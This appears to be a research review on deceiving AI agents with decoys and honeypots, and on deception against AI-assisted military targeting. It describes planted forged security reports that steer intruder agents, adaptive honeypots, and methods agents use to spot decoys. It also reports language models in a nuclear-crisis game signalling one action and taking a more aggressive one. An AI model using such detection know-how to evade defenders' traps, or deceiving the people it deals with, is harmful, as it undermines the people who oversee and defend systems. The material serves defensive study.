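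Tracebit also found that beliefs about traps can strongly affect what agents do. One of its techniques was a forged security report that described the real targets as traps. Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without added decoys, but in only 2 of 40 when the forged report was the only addition. Some agents accepted the report's warnings and stopped early.

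In Bell and Whaley's terms, the forged report is repackaging, because it gives a real object the cues of something else. An army could do the same by making its real tanks look like dummies. The more an opponent worries about decoys, the better this should work.

### Decoys beside a working path

An intruder that has already found a way in doesn't need bait. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had an agent with 9.7 billion parameters try to extract records from a practice system that had a real leak and several decoys. The agent used the leak, reached the records in six requests and never touched a decoy. The result was the same with fixed and adaptive decoys, but each was tested only once, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen.

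Ghifiardi then put the bait where the leak had been and tested a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, 20 times under each condition.

| Defence | Records stolen | Intruder detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, no bait | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, bait in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented all the thefts, and the bait identified the intruder. Since no thefts were left for the bait to prevent, the trial could not have shown that it gave any further protection. The instructions also told the agent where to look, which made it much more likely to encounter the bait.

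In another of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent that was allowed to use the system took the bait. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it found the planted one, used that instead and lost its access. The CIA's list of maxims includes a warning about unwanted effects on one's own side, and this is a simple example. A person who already has a working key has little reason to try another one found in an odd place. Defenders usually assume that only intruders touch bait, but that assumption is weaker when their own staff includes AI agents.

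In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested a decoy that adapted its replies to the intruder's actions. They placed it beside a real weakness and ran eight publicly available attack agents, each with two models and three runs per pairing. The agents succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 of 48 with the decoy. Eleven of the 16 agent-model pairings did no worse with the decoy than without it.

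Five of the eight lost successes came from two agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When the same two agents ran the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they still succeeded in five of six runs. With only three runs per pairing, this is weak evidence that better models resist decoys. In Tracebit's experience, more capable models are also harder to deceive, and the company reports this even though it sells decoys. In the questionnaire, however, frontier models did no better than others.

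### Decoys that adapt to the agent

Early decoys for AI intruders were mostly fixed in advance. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presented some designed to exploit weaknesses of language models, such as their biases and limited memory. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fixed decoys of this general kind against agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Each agent had three attempts at each of 15 web applications, with up to 200 steps per attempt. The agents broke into as many applications with the decoys as without them.

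The records of these attacks suggest why the 13 decoys failed. The agents ignored six because those decoys had nothing to do with what the agents were trying at the time. They abandoned five more after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agent already had an attack that was working. Magruder's principle predicts the six failures from irrelevance, since bait that doesn't fit what the target already believes must first change the target's mind.

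The researchers then built AgentSnare, a fake computer system that grows as the intruding agent explores it. When the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a language model writes one that fits what the agent seems to be looking for. A separate program records everything the agent has seen, so that later answers don't contradict earlier ones. The table compares AgentSnare with two other honeypots.

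| Defence | Applications broken into, out of 60 | Share of steps spent on decoys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| Fixed decoys | 29 | – |
| A honeypot with scripted replies | 19 | 16% |
| A honeypot with replies from a language model | 13 | 28% |
| AgentSnare | 0 | 50% |

Lost time probably explains only part of the result, because the agents still had half of their steps for other things. They also came to believe that they had succeeded. Across all the runs, they submitted 724 claims of success, 648 of them based on evidence from the decoy. AgentSnare therefore both drained the agents' attention and used M-type deception, which makes the target confident of one wrong answer. It also worked against *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), an agent built to look for honeypots.

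Consistency seems to have mattered as much as writing skill. In another test, against a different attacker, GPT-6 Luna wrote the false files. The attacker broke into six of 15 applications when there was no defence, four when the program ran without keeping its record, and one when it kept the record. The wartime British had the same problem with their double agents, whose stories had to agree with what they had already told the Germans.

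The model that wrote AgentSnare's files in the main trial had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. To train it, the researchers generated several possible files for each request from a simulated intruder, simulated the intruder's reaction to each, and selected the file that best kept the intruder engaged. The simulated intruder ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was not one of the four models in the trial.

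The Go attackers did poorly against a program they hadn't practised on, whereas these decoys worked against four unfamiliar models. Perhaps language models are more alike in pursuing promising files than Go programs are in the exact mistakes they make. But training was only part of the reason the decoys worked. In the further test, the same small model cut the number of applications broken into from six to three without this training, and to none with it.

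An adaptive decoy is not always better than a good fixed plan. Roh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's code in advance and plan where to put bait. Once an intruder touched the bait or attacked a place the plan had predicted, a program sent all the intruder's later requests to a copy of the application. On 40 known weaknesses, the fixed plan reduced Claude Opus 4.8's successful attacks from 26 to 5 and ARTEX's from 20 to none, although only 31 of ARTEX's runs with the plan were valid. Another version also wrote new bait during the attack and had stricter rules for spotting intruders. Opus 4.8 succeeded once against it, which was not a significant improvement over the fixed plan.

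The new bait could not improve the defense against ARTEX, because the fixed plan had already stopped every attack on the real application. The system also began writing the new bait only after the intruder had moved to the copy. In about half of its runs against the two versions, ARTEX found a real weakness and exploited it correctly, but on the copy rather than the real application.

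## Does warning an AI agent about deception protect it?

An AI agent's operator can warn it in one sentence that it may meet decoys. The warning might help the agent avoid them, but it might also make the agent avoid real targets. An agent that gives up touches no decoys and so avoids detection, but it fails at its task. A trial should therefore measure the agent's progress as well as its contact with decoys.

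### What a warning did to people

The Tularosa study tried this on professional testers, whom organisations hire to find weak points in their networks by attacking them. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results of 123 of them. Each tester spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of the testers, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but could not be broken into. About half of each group was warned that there might be deception on the network.

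The table shows averages per tester. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows machines, and some of the real machines were open to it.

| | Testers | EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines | Successful attacks of any kind reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

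The warning had no significant effect without decoys. Decoys hindered the testers with or without a warning, and testers who were warned and also faced decoys made the least progress.

Where there were decoys, warned testers touched the first one after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned testers, and aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys. But only 11 warned testers tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned testers. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning led people to look for the deception. Any contact with a decoy can set off an alarm, so an intruder who looks for decoys gives himself away sooner.

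Only one tester correctly identified any decoys, and that tester also mistook several real machines for decoys. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the tester reported. Another tester, warned about a network that had no decoys, complained that it was full of deception.

The evidence that a warning adds to the effect of decoys is weaker than the evidence that decoys work. It rests mainly on the number of attacks, which fell from 2.90 to 0.87. Reported successes hardly differed (2.3 and 1.9), and the testers' screens showed about as many EternalBlue success messages in the warned group (107) as in the unwarned group (93). The warned testers may have attacked less often but chosen their targets better.

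Unwarned testers who faced decoys also kept repeating attacks that had failed. Their screens showed 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because the testers blamed themselves or their tools rather than suspecting a decoy.

A perfectly rational tester might also have persisted. Suppose an attack works half the time on a real machine and never on a decoy, so each failure halves the odds that the machine is real. A tester who starts out 99 per cent sure that the machine is real needs seven failures before a decoy becomes more likely, while one who starts at 50 per cent needs one. The warning could therefore have saved effort just by changing the testers' priors. Distinguishing this from bias would require data on how often each tester attacked each machine.

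The testers had only one day, although more than half said their usual assignments last a week or longer. They also faced no consequences if a decoy exposed them, so real intruders might react to a warning with more caution.

### Telling an agent that decoys may exist

In 2026 Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested ten language models as intruders in a cloud computing account. OffSeq's *Testing offensive AI agents in a cloud lab with deception tech* reproduces a notice, apparently about the same trials, that describes them as a repetition of the Tularosa study. Brucato's *Webinar* (2026) reports 951 runs. Agents that gained administrator privileges took 14 minutes on average. In 95.9 per cent of the runs that compromised the account, a decoy raised the alarm first.

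According to Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026), warning the agents of possible deception reduced the rate of full compromise from 20 to 3 per cent. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a follow-up study with five of the models, defines full compromise as gaining an administrator's powers and setting up lasting access. An agent that fell short of this could still have stolen data, so the other 97 per cent of runs may not all have been failures.

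Tracebit's explanation is that an agent that suspects bait has to slow down and second-guess everything it finds. But the company's guide gives no figures for how often warned agents touched decoys, so one can't tell whether those agents avoided decoys or did less of everything.

Tracebit also has a commercial interest in the result. When it announced the research, it called AI attackers "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", because its customers had begun to ask whether decoys still worked. A finding that the mere possibility of decoys severely hinders an intruder is good for its business, so the figures need independent replication.

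*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), a study of honeypots for web applications, found no such drop. Agents attacked real applications with a known weakness, each with a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password. Some agents were told nothing about honeypots. Others were told that the application might be a honeypot and that they could report it and leave. A third group was told the same and was also ordered to hide its intentions. The table shows how often each group reached the goal.

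| Agent | No mention of honeypots | Told of possible honeypots | Also told to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent with Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 59% | 53% |
| Simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 69% | 70% |
| Claude Code | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Gemini CLI | 91% | 89% | 86% |

Each figure comes from five attempts at each of 16 applications. The largest change after the warning was a 14-point improvement for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with so few attempts even that could be chance. The warning did not make these agents abandon many real targets.

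Warning the agents did not make them good at recognising honeypots either. When a language model wrote the honeypot's replies, the agents identified it only 24 per cent of the time on average. Gemini CLI identified more honeypots than the others, but it also called real applications honeypots at a similarly high rate, so Vero and colleagues consider its verdicts unreliable. For example, if an agent flagged 60 per cent of honeypots and 50 per cent of real systems, a honeypot verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and would hardly be worth acting on.

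### Telling an agent what to look for

Specific knowledge can help much more than a general warning. The developers of *Rouxii*, the agent built to look for honeypots, ran it with and without an explanation of the signs that give common honeypots away, such as a login that accepts any password. Only the prompts differed between the two versions, which used the same three open models and the same tools. The agent correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19 per cent) without the explanation and 979 (97 per cent) with it.

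The telltale signs appeared in more than 99 per cent of cases in both versions, so the uninformed models had the evidence but did not connect it with deception. In Bayesian terms, they gave those signs a likelihood ratio close to 1. A model can therefore reason well from the evidence it recognises and still miss a decoy because it doesn't know what a fake looks like.

The jump from 19 to 97 per cent probably overstates how much the knowledge would help elsewhere. Most of the honeypots imitated industrial equipment, and the test network contained none of the real equipment, so an agent could have scored perfectly on that part by calling every industrial device a honeypot. The trial included both real and fake examples only for remote login servers.

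| Remote login servers | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots correctly identified | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Real servers called honeypots | 7 of 142 (5%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

This is still a large improvement, and both kinds of error became rarer. The likelihood ratio of a "honeypot" verdict rose from about 14 to about 140. If one server in five is a decoy, such a verdict is right 78 per cent of the time without the explanation and 97 per cent of the time with it. If only one server in a hundred is a decoy, the figures fall to 12 and 58 per cent. As with the alarms that a deceiver sets off on purpose, the value of the verdict depends on the base rate, here the share of servers that are decoys. Even a well-trained agent could therefore be wrong about many of the machines it avoids in a network with few decoys.

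Two older attack agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, had no such explanation. They wrongly labelled about 19 per cent of the real servers they judged as honeypots, and they missed most of the actual honeypots. An agent that does not know the signs of a honeypot can therefore make both kinds of error.

Xie and colleagues used ordinary programs to detect decoys and let the language model choose among the remaining targets. Their test had 12 real machines and eight honeypots. Before the agent tried to break in, one program compared each machine's replies to unusual messages with those of known honeypots. It rejected none of the real machines, while simpler methods rejected one, but it caught only four of the eight honeypots. Twelve real machines are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A program that wrongly rejected one real machine in ten would still have a 28 per cent chance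 of rejecting none of the 12.

Another program checked each machine after the agent had got in, partly by testing whether the machine could send data to an outside computer. It correctly told real machines from honeypots on all 16 machines the researchers tried it on. However, they had set up the real machines to allow such connections and the honeypots to block them. If an organisation blocks outgoing connections on its real machines, those would look like honeypots too.

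### When to avoid a suspected decoy

Recognising a possible decoy doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose a real target is worth G to the intruder, touching a decoy costs it L, and the probability that a given target is a decoy is p. Attacking is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L)

If an intruder loses nothing by touching a decoy, as was the case for the models in the Honeyquest questionnaire, it should attack however suspicious it is. If the loss from touching a decoy equals the gain from a real target, the intruder should walk away once p, the probability that the target is a decoy, exceeds 50 per cent. If the loss is nine times the gain, for instance because the defender would shut down a long operation, the limit is 10 per cent.

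The limit on p is lower when the intruder could use its effort elsewhere. If the same effort would gain A elsewhere, the intruder should attack only if p is below (G − A) / (G + L). With G and L both at 10 and A at 6, the limit drops from 50 to 20 per cent.

Xie and colleagues built a similar rule into their agent. It multiplied the severity of a machine's weakness, scored up to 1, by a score for how genuine the machine seemed, then subtracted 0.438 times the remaining suspicion. This rule favours attacking a machine with the most severe weakness until suspicion reaches about 70 per cent, and one with a weakness half as severe until about 53 per cent. The 0.438 figure came from the average amount wasted on honeypots in an earlier trial, and an intruder who feared exposure would set it much higher. A further term made the agent less willing to return to machines on which it had already spent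 money.

The same rule can explain why a bare warning had such different effects. Suppose an intruder faces 100 machines, 20 of which are decoys. Without a warning, it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that any machine is a decoy. A bare warning raises this to 20 per cent for every machine. If the intruder knows the signs of a decoy, it can recognise decoys as reliably as the informed Rouxii agent recognised fake login servers. The table shows which machines it should attack if it has no better use for its time.

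| What the intruder knows | A decoy costs as much as a real machine is worth | A decoy costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 real, 20 decoys | 80 real, 20 decoys |
| Some machines are decoys | 80 real, 20 decoys | None |
| How to recognise a decoy | About 79 real, fewer than 1 decoy | About 79 real, fewer than 1 decoy |

Warning an intruder about deception without describing the signs makes it more suspicious of everything but doesn't help it choose between targets. The warning therefore changes nothing when the intruder can tolerate a mistake, and stops it completely when it can't. Knowing the signs of deception helps the intruder in both cases.

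Each agent in *Honeyval* had only one application to attack, so leaving meant certain failure, while a mistake only used up part of its budget. It is therefore unsurprising that the agents carried on after a warning. Tracebit's agents had a whole cloud account to explore, so they could give up on the riskiest steps and still achieve something. In the follow-up study, which used an account with about 300 resources, Tracebit also told the agents to act stealthily where possible. If the earlier instructions were similar, the agents in the earlier study also had reason to treat contact with a decoy as a serious failure.

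The orders to hide did not consistently reduce success in *Honeyval*, so stealth alone probably does not explain Tracebit's result. A model may also take any mention of deception in its instructions as a sign that its operator wants caution. Researchers could test this by giving every agent the same warning but varying the stated penalty for touching a decoy.

The people in the Tularosa study fit the table less well. The warning was vague and touching a decoy only wasted their time, so they had little reason to attack fewer real machines. But their job was to report on the network, and they may have thought that included finding the deception. An AI agent with similarly open-ended instructions might also start looking for decoys instead of its target.

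### Planting the warning

Cox (2026) noted in *Context bombs* that warning an AI agent reduced the damage it did, but that defenders could not use this because they do not write the attacker's prompts. By October, his company had got around this by leaving the warning where the agent would read it.

This forged security report, on its own, stopped four models in almost every run. The account contained ordinary decoys with or without the report, so the agents had some reason to believe it. Unlike a bare warning, the report also named particular targets, and the agents that accepted it avoided exactly those targets.

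When Tracebit combined the report with its eight other techniques, the same four models reached no objectives in 40 runs. Claude Opus still reached an objective in three of its ten runs, GLM in two, and Astra in eight. But Astra completed 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. The combined trial can't show how well Astra would have resisted the report alone.

An agent could have resisted by considering who might have written the report. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a target is a decoy. Touching a decoy would set it back by as much as a real target is worth, so it should attack if that chance is below 50 per cent. A genuine report would label 90 per cent of decoys and 5 per cent of real targets as decoys. A forged one would label every real target a decoy and leave the decoys unmarked. The agent then finds a report that calls this target a decoy.

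| Chance that the report is forged | Likelihood ratio for a decoy | Probability that the target is a decoy | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 82% | Avoid |
| 10% | 5.6 | 58% | Avoid |
| 20% | 3 | 43% | Attack |
| 50% | 0.9 | 18% | Attack |

In this example, a modest suspicion of the report is enough to lead the agent back to the right choice. But if the harm from touching a decoy were nine times the value of a real target, the agent should avoid the target even at a 50 per cent chance of forgery. The results don't show whether the four models gave too little thought to forgery or judged it unlikely and reasoned correctly from there. The second explanation would be reasonable, since few organisations have planted such reports so far.

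The CIA's maxim about planting false plans with care assumes that a target distrusts valuable information that comes too easily. A document listing the defender's traps is that kind of information for an intruder, but an AI agent warned only about false passwords and fake machines might still trust it. The agent's operator would also have to warn it that such lists can be forged.

Tracebit expects its research to enter future models' training data soon. Those models might then learn that a target labelled as a decoy is probably real. The defender could respond by labelling its actual decoys as decoys, which would attract those models to them. Once both sides expected this, the labels would be as uninformative as the dummy camp is between fully rational enemies, and the intruder would have to judge each target by signs that are harder to fake.

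## What is known from armed forces and simulated crises?

In the network trials, researchers could log every decoy an agent touched. Armed forces rarely publish such data, and they have good reason to keep a working trick secret. The evidence on deceiving a force that uses AI therefore varies widely in quality. The strongest is a combat record in which someone saw a real enemy react. Exercises are weaker because their organisers choose the conditions. Simulations with language models are even less like war, and much of the remaining evidence is opinion.

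### A Chinese exercise and the doctrine behind it

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) gives the clearest account of decoys deceiving AI-assisted targeting, in a mock night battle at Zhurihe, a Chinese army training ground. The Blue Force fired on the Red Force's artillery in waves and seemed to have destroyed it. When Blue began moving its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander explained that he had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified these as real, and by firing at them Blue revealed the positions of its own guns.

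Red clearly gained from the deception, which meets the test Daniel and colleagues recommend. But the account doesn't show that AI was the weak point, since officers studying the same sensor data without AI might have fired at the same decoys. The explanation also comes from the winning commander, whose army is promoting this kind of deception.

Part of Red's advantage doesn't depend on who or what chooses Blue's targets, because any gun that fires reveals itself. Suppose Blue gains 10 points for destroying a real gun and loses 4 points each time it reveals a gun by firing. Blue should then fire only at targets that are more than 40 per cent likely to be real. If Blue can't tell real guns from dummies and Red has one dummy for every real gun, Blue should fire, though it will waste half its shots. If Red has two dummies per real gun, only a third of the targets are real, so Blue should hold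 its fire, and Red's guns survive.

Defense One also describes the wider doctrine, which the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, set out in May 2025. The doctrine divides the enemy's AI into three targets, each with a counterpart in the older theory.

| Target | Methods | Counterpart in deception theory |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Junk data, corrupted examples, false radar, heat and visual signatures | Decoys and false reports |
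| Algorithms | Inputs crafted to confuse a system or send it on fruitless searches | Exploiting a misspecified model |
| Computing power | Strikes on data centres, floods of electromagnetic noise | Overloading a staff's attention |

In August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. Chinese companies also advertise decoys, such as inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, but the advertisements are not evidence that the decoys work.

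American doctrine still focuses on deceiving people. According to New America, it normally treats the enemy's surveillance system as a way to get false information to a decision-maker, rather than as the thing to be deceived. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* likewise describes decoys as a way to mislead enemy analysts. Aiming to deceive the system or the decision-maker leads to the same plan when an officer approves each strike, but the plans differ when a weapon selects its own target, because there may be no officer to mislead.

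### Decoys in Ukraine

New America illustrates three of the CIA's ten maxims with examples from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine applied Magruder's principle before its 2024 offensive into the Russian region of Kursk by encouraging the existing belief that it could not attack on a large scale. Its long-range strikes illustrate the maxim that surprise can take several forms. Russia exploits the limits of human information processing, the subject of the third maxim, by sending dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences and confuse its commanders.

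These cases come from combat, but they illustrate the maxims rather than test them, because a test would also need cases in which a force followed a maxim and failed. The drone example fits its maxim only in part, because decoy drones would also use up a fully automatic defence's missiles.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes Russia's unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, which carry a lens that makes them look much like armed Shahed drones on radar. By media accounts, these decoys have made up half of the drones in Russian attacks. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars.

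Suppose an armed drone would do $800,000 of damage, and a missile that always hits costs $500,000. The missile is worth firing at a drone that is certainly armed. But if half the drones are decoys that look the same as armed ones on radar, a hit prevents only $400,000 of damage on average, so even a flawless reasoner with plenty of missiles would lose money by firing. Ukraine has developed an interceptor drone, the Sting, that costs only $2,500. At that price, it would be worth shooting at every drone even if only one in 300 were armed, so Ukraine can counter the decoys without learning to recognise them.

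Maurin also describes a deception from his own service at Pokrovsk in January 2025. His unit didn't know whether Russian troops had taken a trench, so he radioed for help as if he were in it. Within two minutes, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to search the trench. The call had deceived the Russians who were listening, and their reaction revealed who held the position.

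This is a first-hand combat record, though of a single case, and Maurin has since founded a company that makes decoys. The deception targeted people. Maurin argues that decoys could also mislead automated classifiers or waste their capacity, but he says this is a proposal, not something he observed. He expects a decoy to work best when it is new, because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake.

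### Stripes, mannequins and dummy launchers

In 2026 Russian troops began using tricks that observers believe are meant to fool machines. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reported in June that they were painting vehicles with vivid stripes, much like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an expert on aerospace and AI at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint might work better than many people realise. It puts the vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the pictures the AI was trained on.

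Humphreys also expects any one pattern to work only briefly. Once the drones' developers have pictures of striped trucks, the stripes could help the drones identify military trucks. Suppose one truck in ten on a road is military, and half of the military trucks have stripes but only one civilian truck in a thousand does. A striped truck is then 98 per cent likely to be military.

A person might notice the stripes at once. Novak (2026) reports in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* that many people doubt the stripes work, because human operators still take part in the key decisions. Both the claim that the stripes work and the doubts about it are opinion. Comparing how often drones hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads would provide better evidence.

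In November, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) described roadside positions where mannequins in military gear imitate the teams that shoot down drones. The analysts who published the footage thought the mannequins were probably meant to fool drones that find and attack targets by themselves. This is a guess, and Militarnyi doesn't mention any attack on them. The mannequins might also fool a person watching a small video screen.

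Other decoys are clearly meant for people. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, from December 2026, describes conspicuous dummy launchers placed near real ones that are much better hidden. An operator who stops searching after finding the dummy will miss the real launcher. But an operator who knows about this placement would search around every dummy, and the decoy would help him find the real launcher.

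These reports show that Russian troops are trying new decoys, which some observers think are meant to fool machines, but they don't show that any decoy has fooled a drone that chooses its own targets.

### What military writers expect

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that AI will help those who hide more than those who search. A force can use complete data on its own units to train a program that generates false signals, while the enemy has to learn from incomplete and possibly false data. They are especially interested in ambiguity-increasing deception, in which an army might fill the battlefield with signals that neither people nor machines can interpret, like an AI-generated picture that resembles a room but contains no recognisable object.

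The evidence supports their general claim better than this particular one. So far, the most successful deceptions of machines have mostly misled them rather than left them uncertain. Red's decoy guns convinced Blue that it was destroying real artillery, and AgentSnare convinced intruders that they had broken in. Ambiguity did stop some of Tracebit's agents, and a warning alone made them more hesitant, but a similar warning had little effect in *Honeyval*. Meaningless signals also show the enemy where to look if they appear only where an army is hiding something, so the army has to produce them over empty ground as well.

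Tangredi, a retired US Navy captain, argued in 2021 that AI is easy to deceive because companies built it for settings where people seldom lie to it. His example is a shopper who has never played tennis but clicks on rackets until online shops treat him as a player. He concludes that armed forces should design AI to expect deception, and that investing in sensors is more important than investing in algorithms.

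The *Rouxii* trials support the first conclusion, since the agent recognised far more honeypots once its prompts described what fakes look like. But expecting an attack is not always enough, since Go programs trained against earlier attackers still lost to new ones. *Rouxii* also counts against Tangredi's preference for sensors, because the agent already had the telltale signs and only lacked knowledge of what they meant. Better sensors help when the existing data show no difference between a decoy and the real thing.

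Other writers expect better sensors to defeat deception. Geist and Blumenthal quote an essay in *Foreign Affairs* predicting that there will be "nowhere to hide" once armies have new kinds of sensor. New America notes that commercial satellites now give almost any force some ability to see through deceptions. This view is based on Jones's advice to open more channels of observation. Suppose a dummy tank passes inspection by a camera 90 per cent of the time, by radar 50 per cent and by a heat sensor 30 per cent. If the three results are independent, it passes all three inspections only 13.5 per cent of the time.

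A better decoy can remove much of this advantage. A decoy that passes each of three sensors 90 per cent of the time passes all three 73 per cent of the time. This explains why the Chinese doctrine covers radar, heat, appearance and even engine vibration together. Such decoys take more money and work to make, so more sensors should at least reduce the number an army can afford. Blue had several kinds of sensor at Zhurihe and still fired at decoys, but this is weak evidence against the view without details of the sensors and decoys.

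Sensors are also better at showing where forces are than why they are there. Before the Kursk offensive, Ukraine exploited a belief about its capabilities. A satellite picture of vehicles near the border would not have shown whether that belief was correct, because the vehicles could have been there for defence.

### When officers and machines decide together

Career concerns, office routine and fear of superiors can help a deceiver fool an all-human staff. These weaknesses remain when the staff uses AI, and officers must also decide when to trust the system. According to Defense One, *PLA Daily* warned in April 2025 that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in its training data. The newspaper proposed adding deception to simulations so that officers practise recognising and overruling bad advice.

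Practice matters because routine work gives officers the wrong idea of when to rely on a system. Suppose a system judges 95 per cent of ordinary cases correctly but only 30 per cent of cases involving enemy deception. An officer without the system judges 80 per cent of ordinary cases and 60 per cent of deceptive ones correctly. The table shows their overall accuracy.

| Share of cases that involve deception | System alone | Officer alone | Officer who overrules only in deceptive cases |
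|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| 20% | 82% | 76% | 88% |
| 60% | 56% | 68% | 74% |

In peacetime, when deception is rare, officers learn to defer to the system. The enemy can then save his deceptions for a battle in which they make up most of the cases, and deferring becomes harmful. General distrust of the system would not solve this. In the middle row, an officer who overruled the system at random would make decisions less accurate, because overruling helps only if he can tell which cases are deceptive.

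Officers also can't correct errors they never see. According to a 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article, sensors produce too much data for people to search, so people will spend more time checking a system's output than looking at the data themselves. The system alerts them only when it finds something it was trained to find.

This makes hiding a real target easier than showing a false one. Suppose a decoy fools the classifier 80 per cent of the time, and then fools the officer who checks the alert in half of those cases. It succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A disguised truck that escapes the classifier 80 per cent of the time succeeds 80 per cent of the time, because the officer receives no alert to check. The article's example is a destroyer whose new paint leads a classifier to label it a container ship, although a person would still recognise it. The striped trucks should therefore work better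 against operators who wait for alerts than against those who watch the video.

Even though the system has no career to protect, officers' career interests can also shape what they ask it. A commander who wants to report a successful strike may ask how many guns it destroyed, but not how many of them could have been dummies. He may also reword a question until he gets the answer he wants. Suppose the system confirms a successful strike 90 per cent of the time when it is real and 30 per cent when it is not, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the commander asks five times and reports only a favourable answer, he will almost always have one after a real success, and 83 per cent of the time after a failure. The ratio falls to about 1.2. This assumes that the five answers are independent, which exaggerates the effect, but headquarters could not know how many times he had asked.

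Units that share one model are much more likely to be fooled all at once. Suppose ten batteries face the same kind of decoy, which fools each of them 30 per cent of the time. If each has its own analysts, who make independent mistakes, the chance that more than half of the batteries are fooled is about 5 per cent. If all ten use the same model and receive similar data, they are fooled together, and the chance is 30 per cent. The average number of batteries fooled is three in both cases.

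A shared model also has an advantage, because one update can correct the error in every unit, whereas human analysts have to learn about a new decoy one by one. Deceivers therefore have a reason to save their best decoy until they can exploit every unit's mistake before the update arrives. They also have to know that the decoy will work. But according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, they will have to practise on their best guess at the enemy's model, so they may discover in battle that they guessed wrong.

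### Language models as leaders in a crisis

An AI system could also mislead a staff by misjudging the enemy's intentions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the language models Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the other's next action. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, and the two could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne scored actions on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw the actions described only in words.

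The models' actions often differed from what they had announced. Claude's signals mostly matched its minor actions, but its major actions usually went further than it had signaled.

| Level of Claude's action | As signalled | Milder than signalled | More aggressive than signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne reports that Claude's opponents failed to adapt, although the pattern was visible in their record of its decisions. They rated Claude's recent signals as highly credible 51 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-5.2's and 21 per cent for Gemini's.

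The opponents' trust may have been more reasonable than the table suggests. The table groups turns by what Claude did, but an opponent has to predict the action from the signal. Claude's signals matched its actions almost three quarters of the time overall, which implies that about four fifths of its actions were minor. In 100 turns, there would be roughly 80 minor actions and 20 major ones, and about 13 of the major ones would go beyond the signal. Even if all 13 followed mild signals, only about one mild signal in six would have led to a major escalation. Opponents who believed Claude were therefore usually right, though a one-in-six chance of nuclear escalation would justify precautions.

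GPT-5.2 misled its opponents in another way. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, mostly because it held back, but won six of the eight with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it had often threatened more than it did. On turn 18, it signalled an action at level 350 but took one at level 80. On turn 19, it signalled and chose nuclear strikes at level 725, which a simulated accident then raised to 1,000. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing its opponent's record of empty threats. In another game, Gemini wrote that such "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat.

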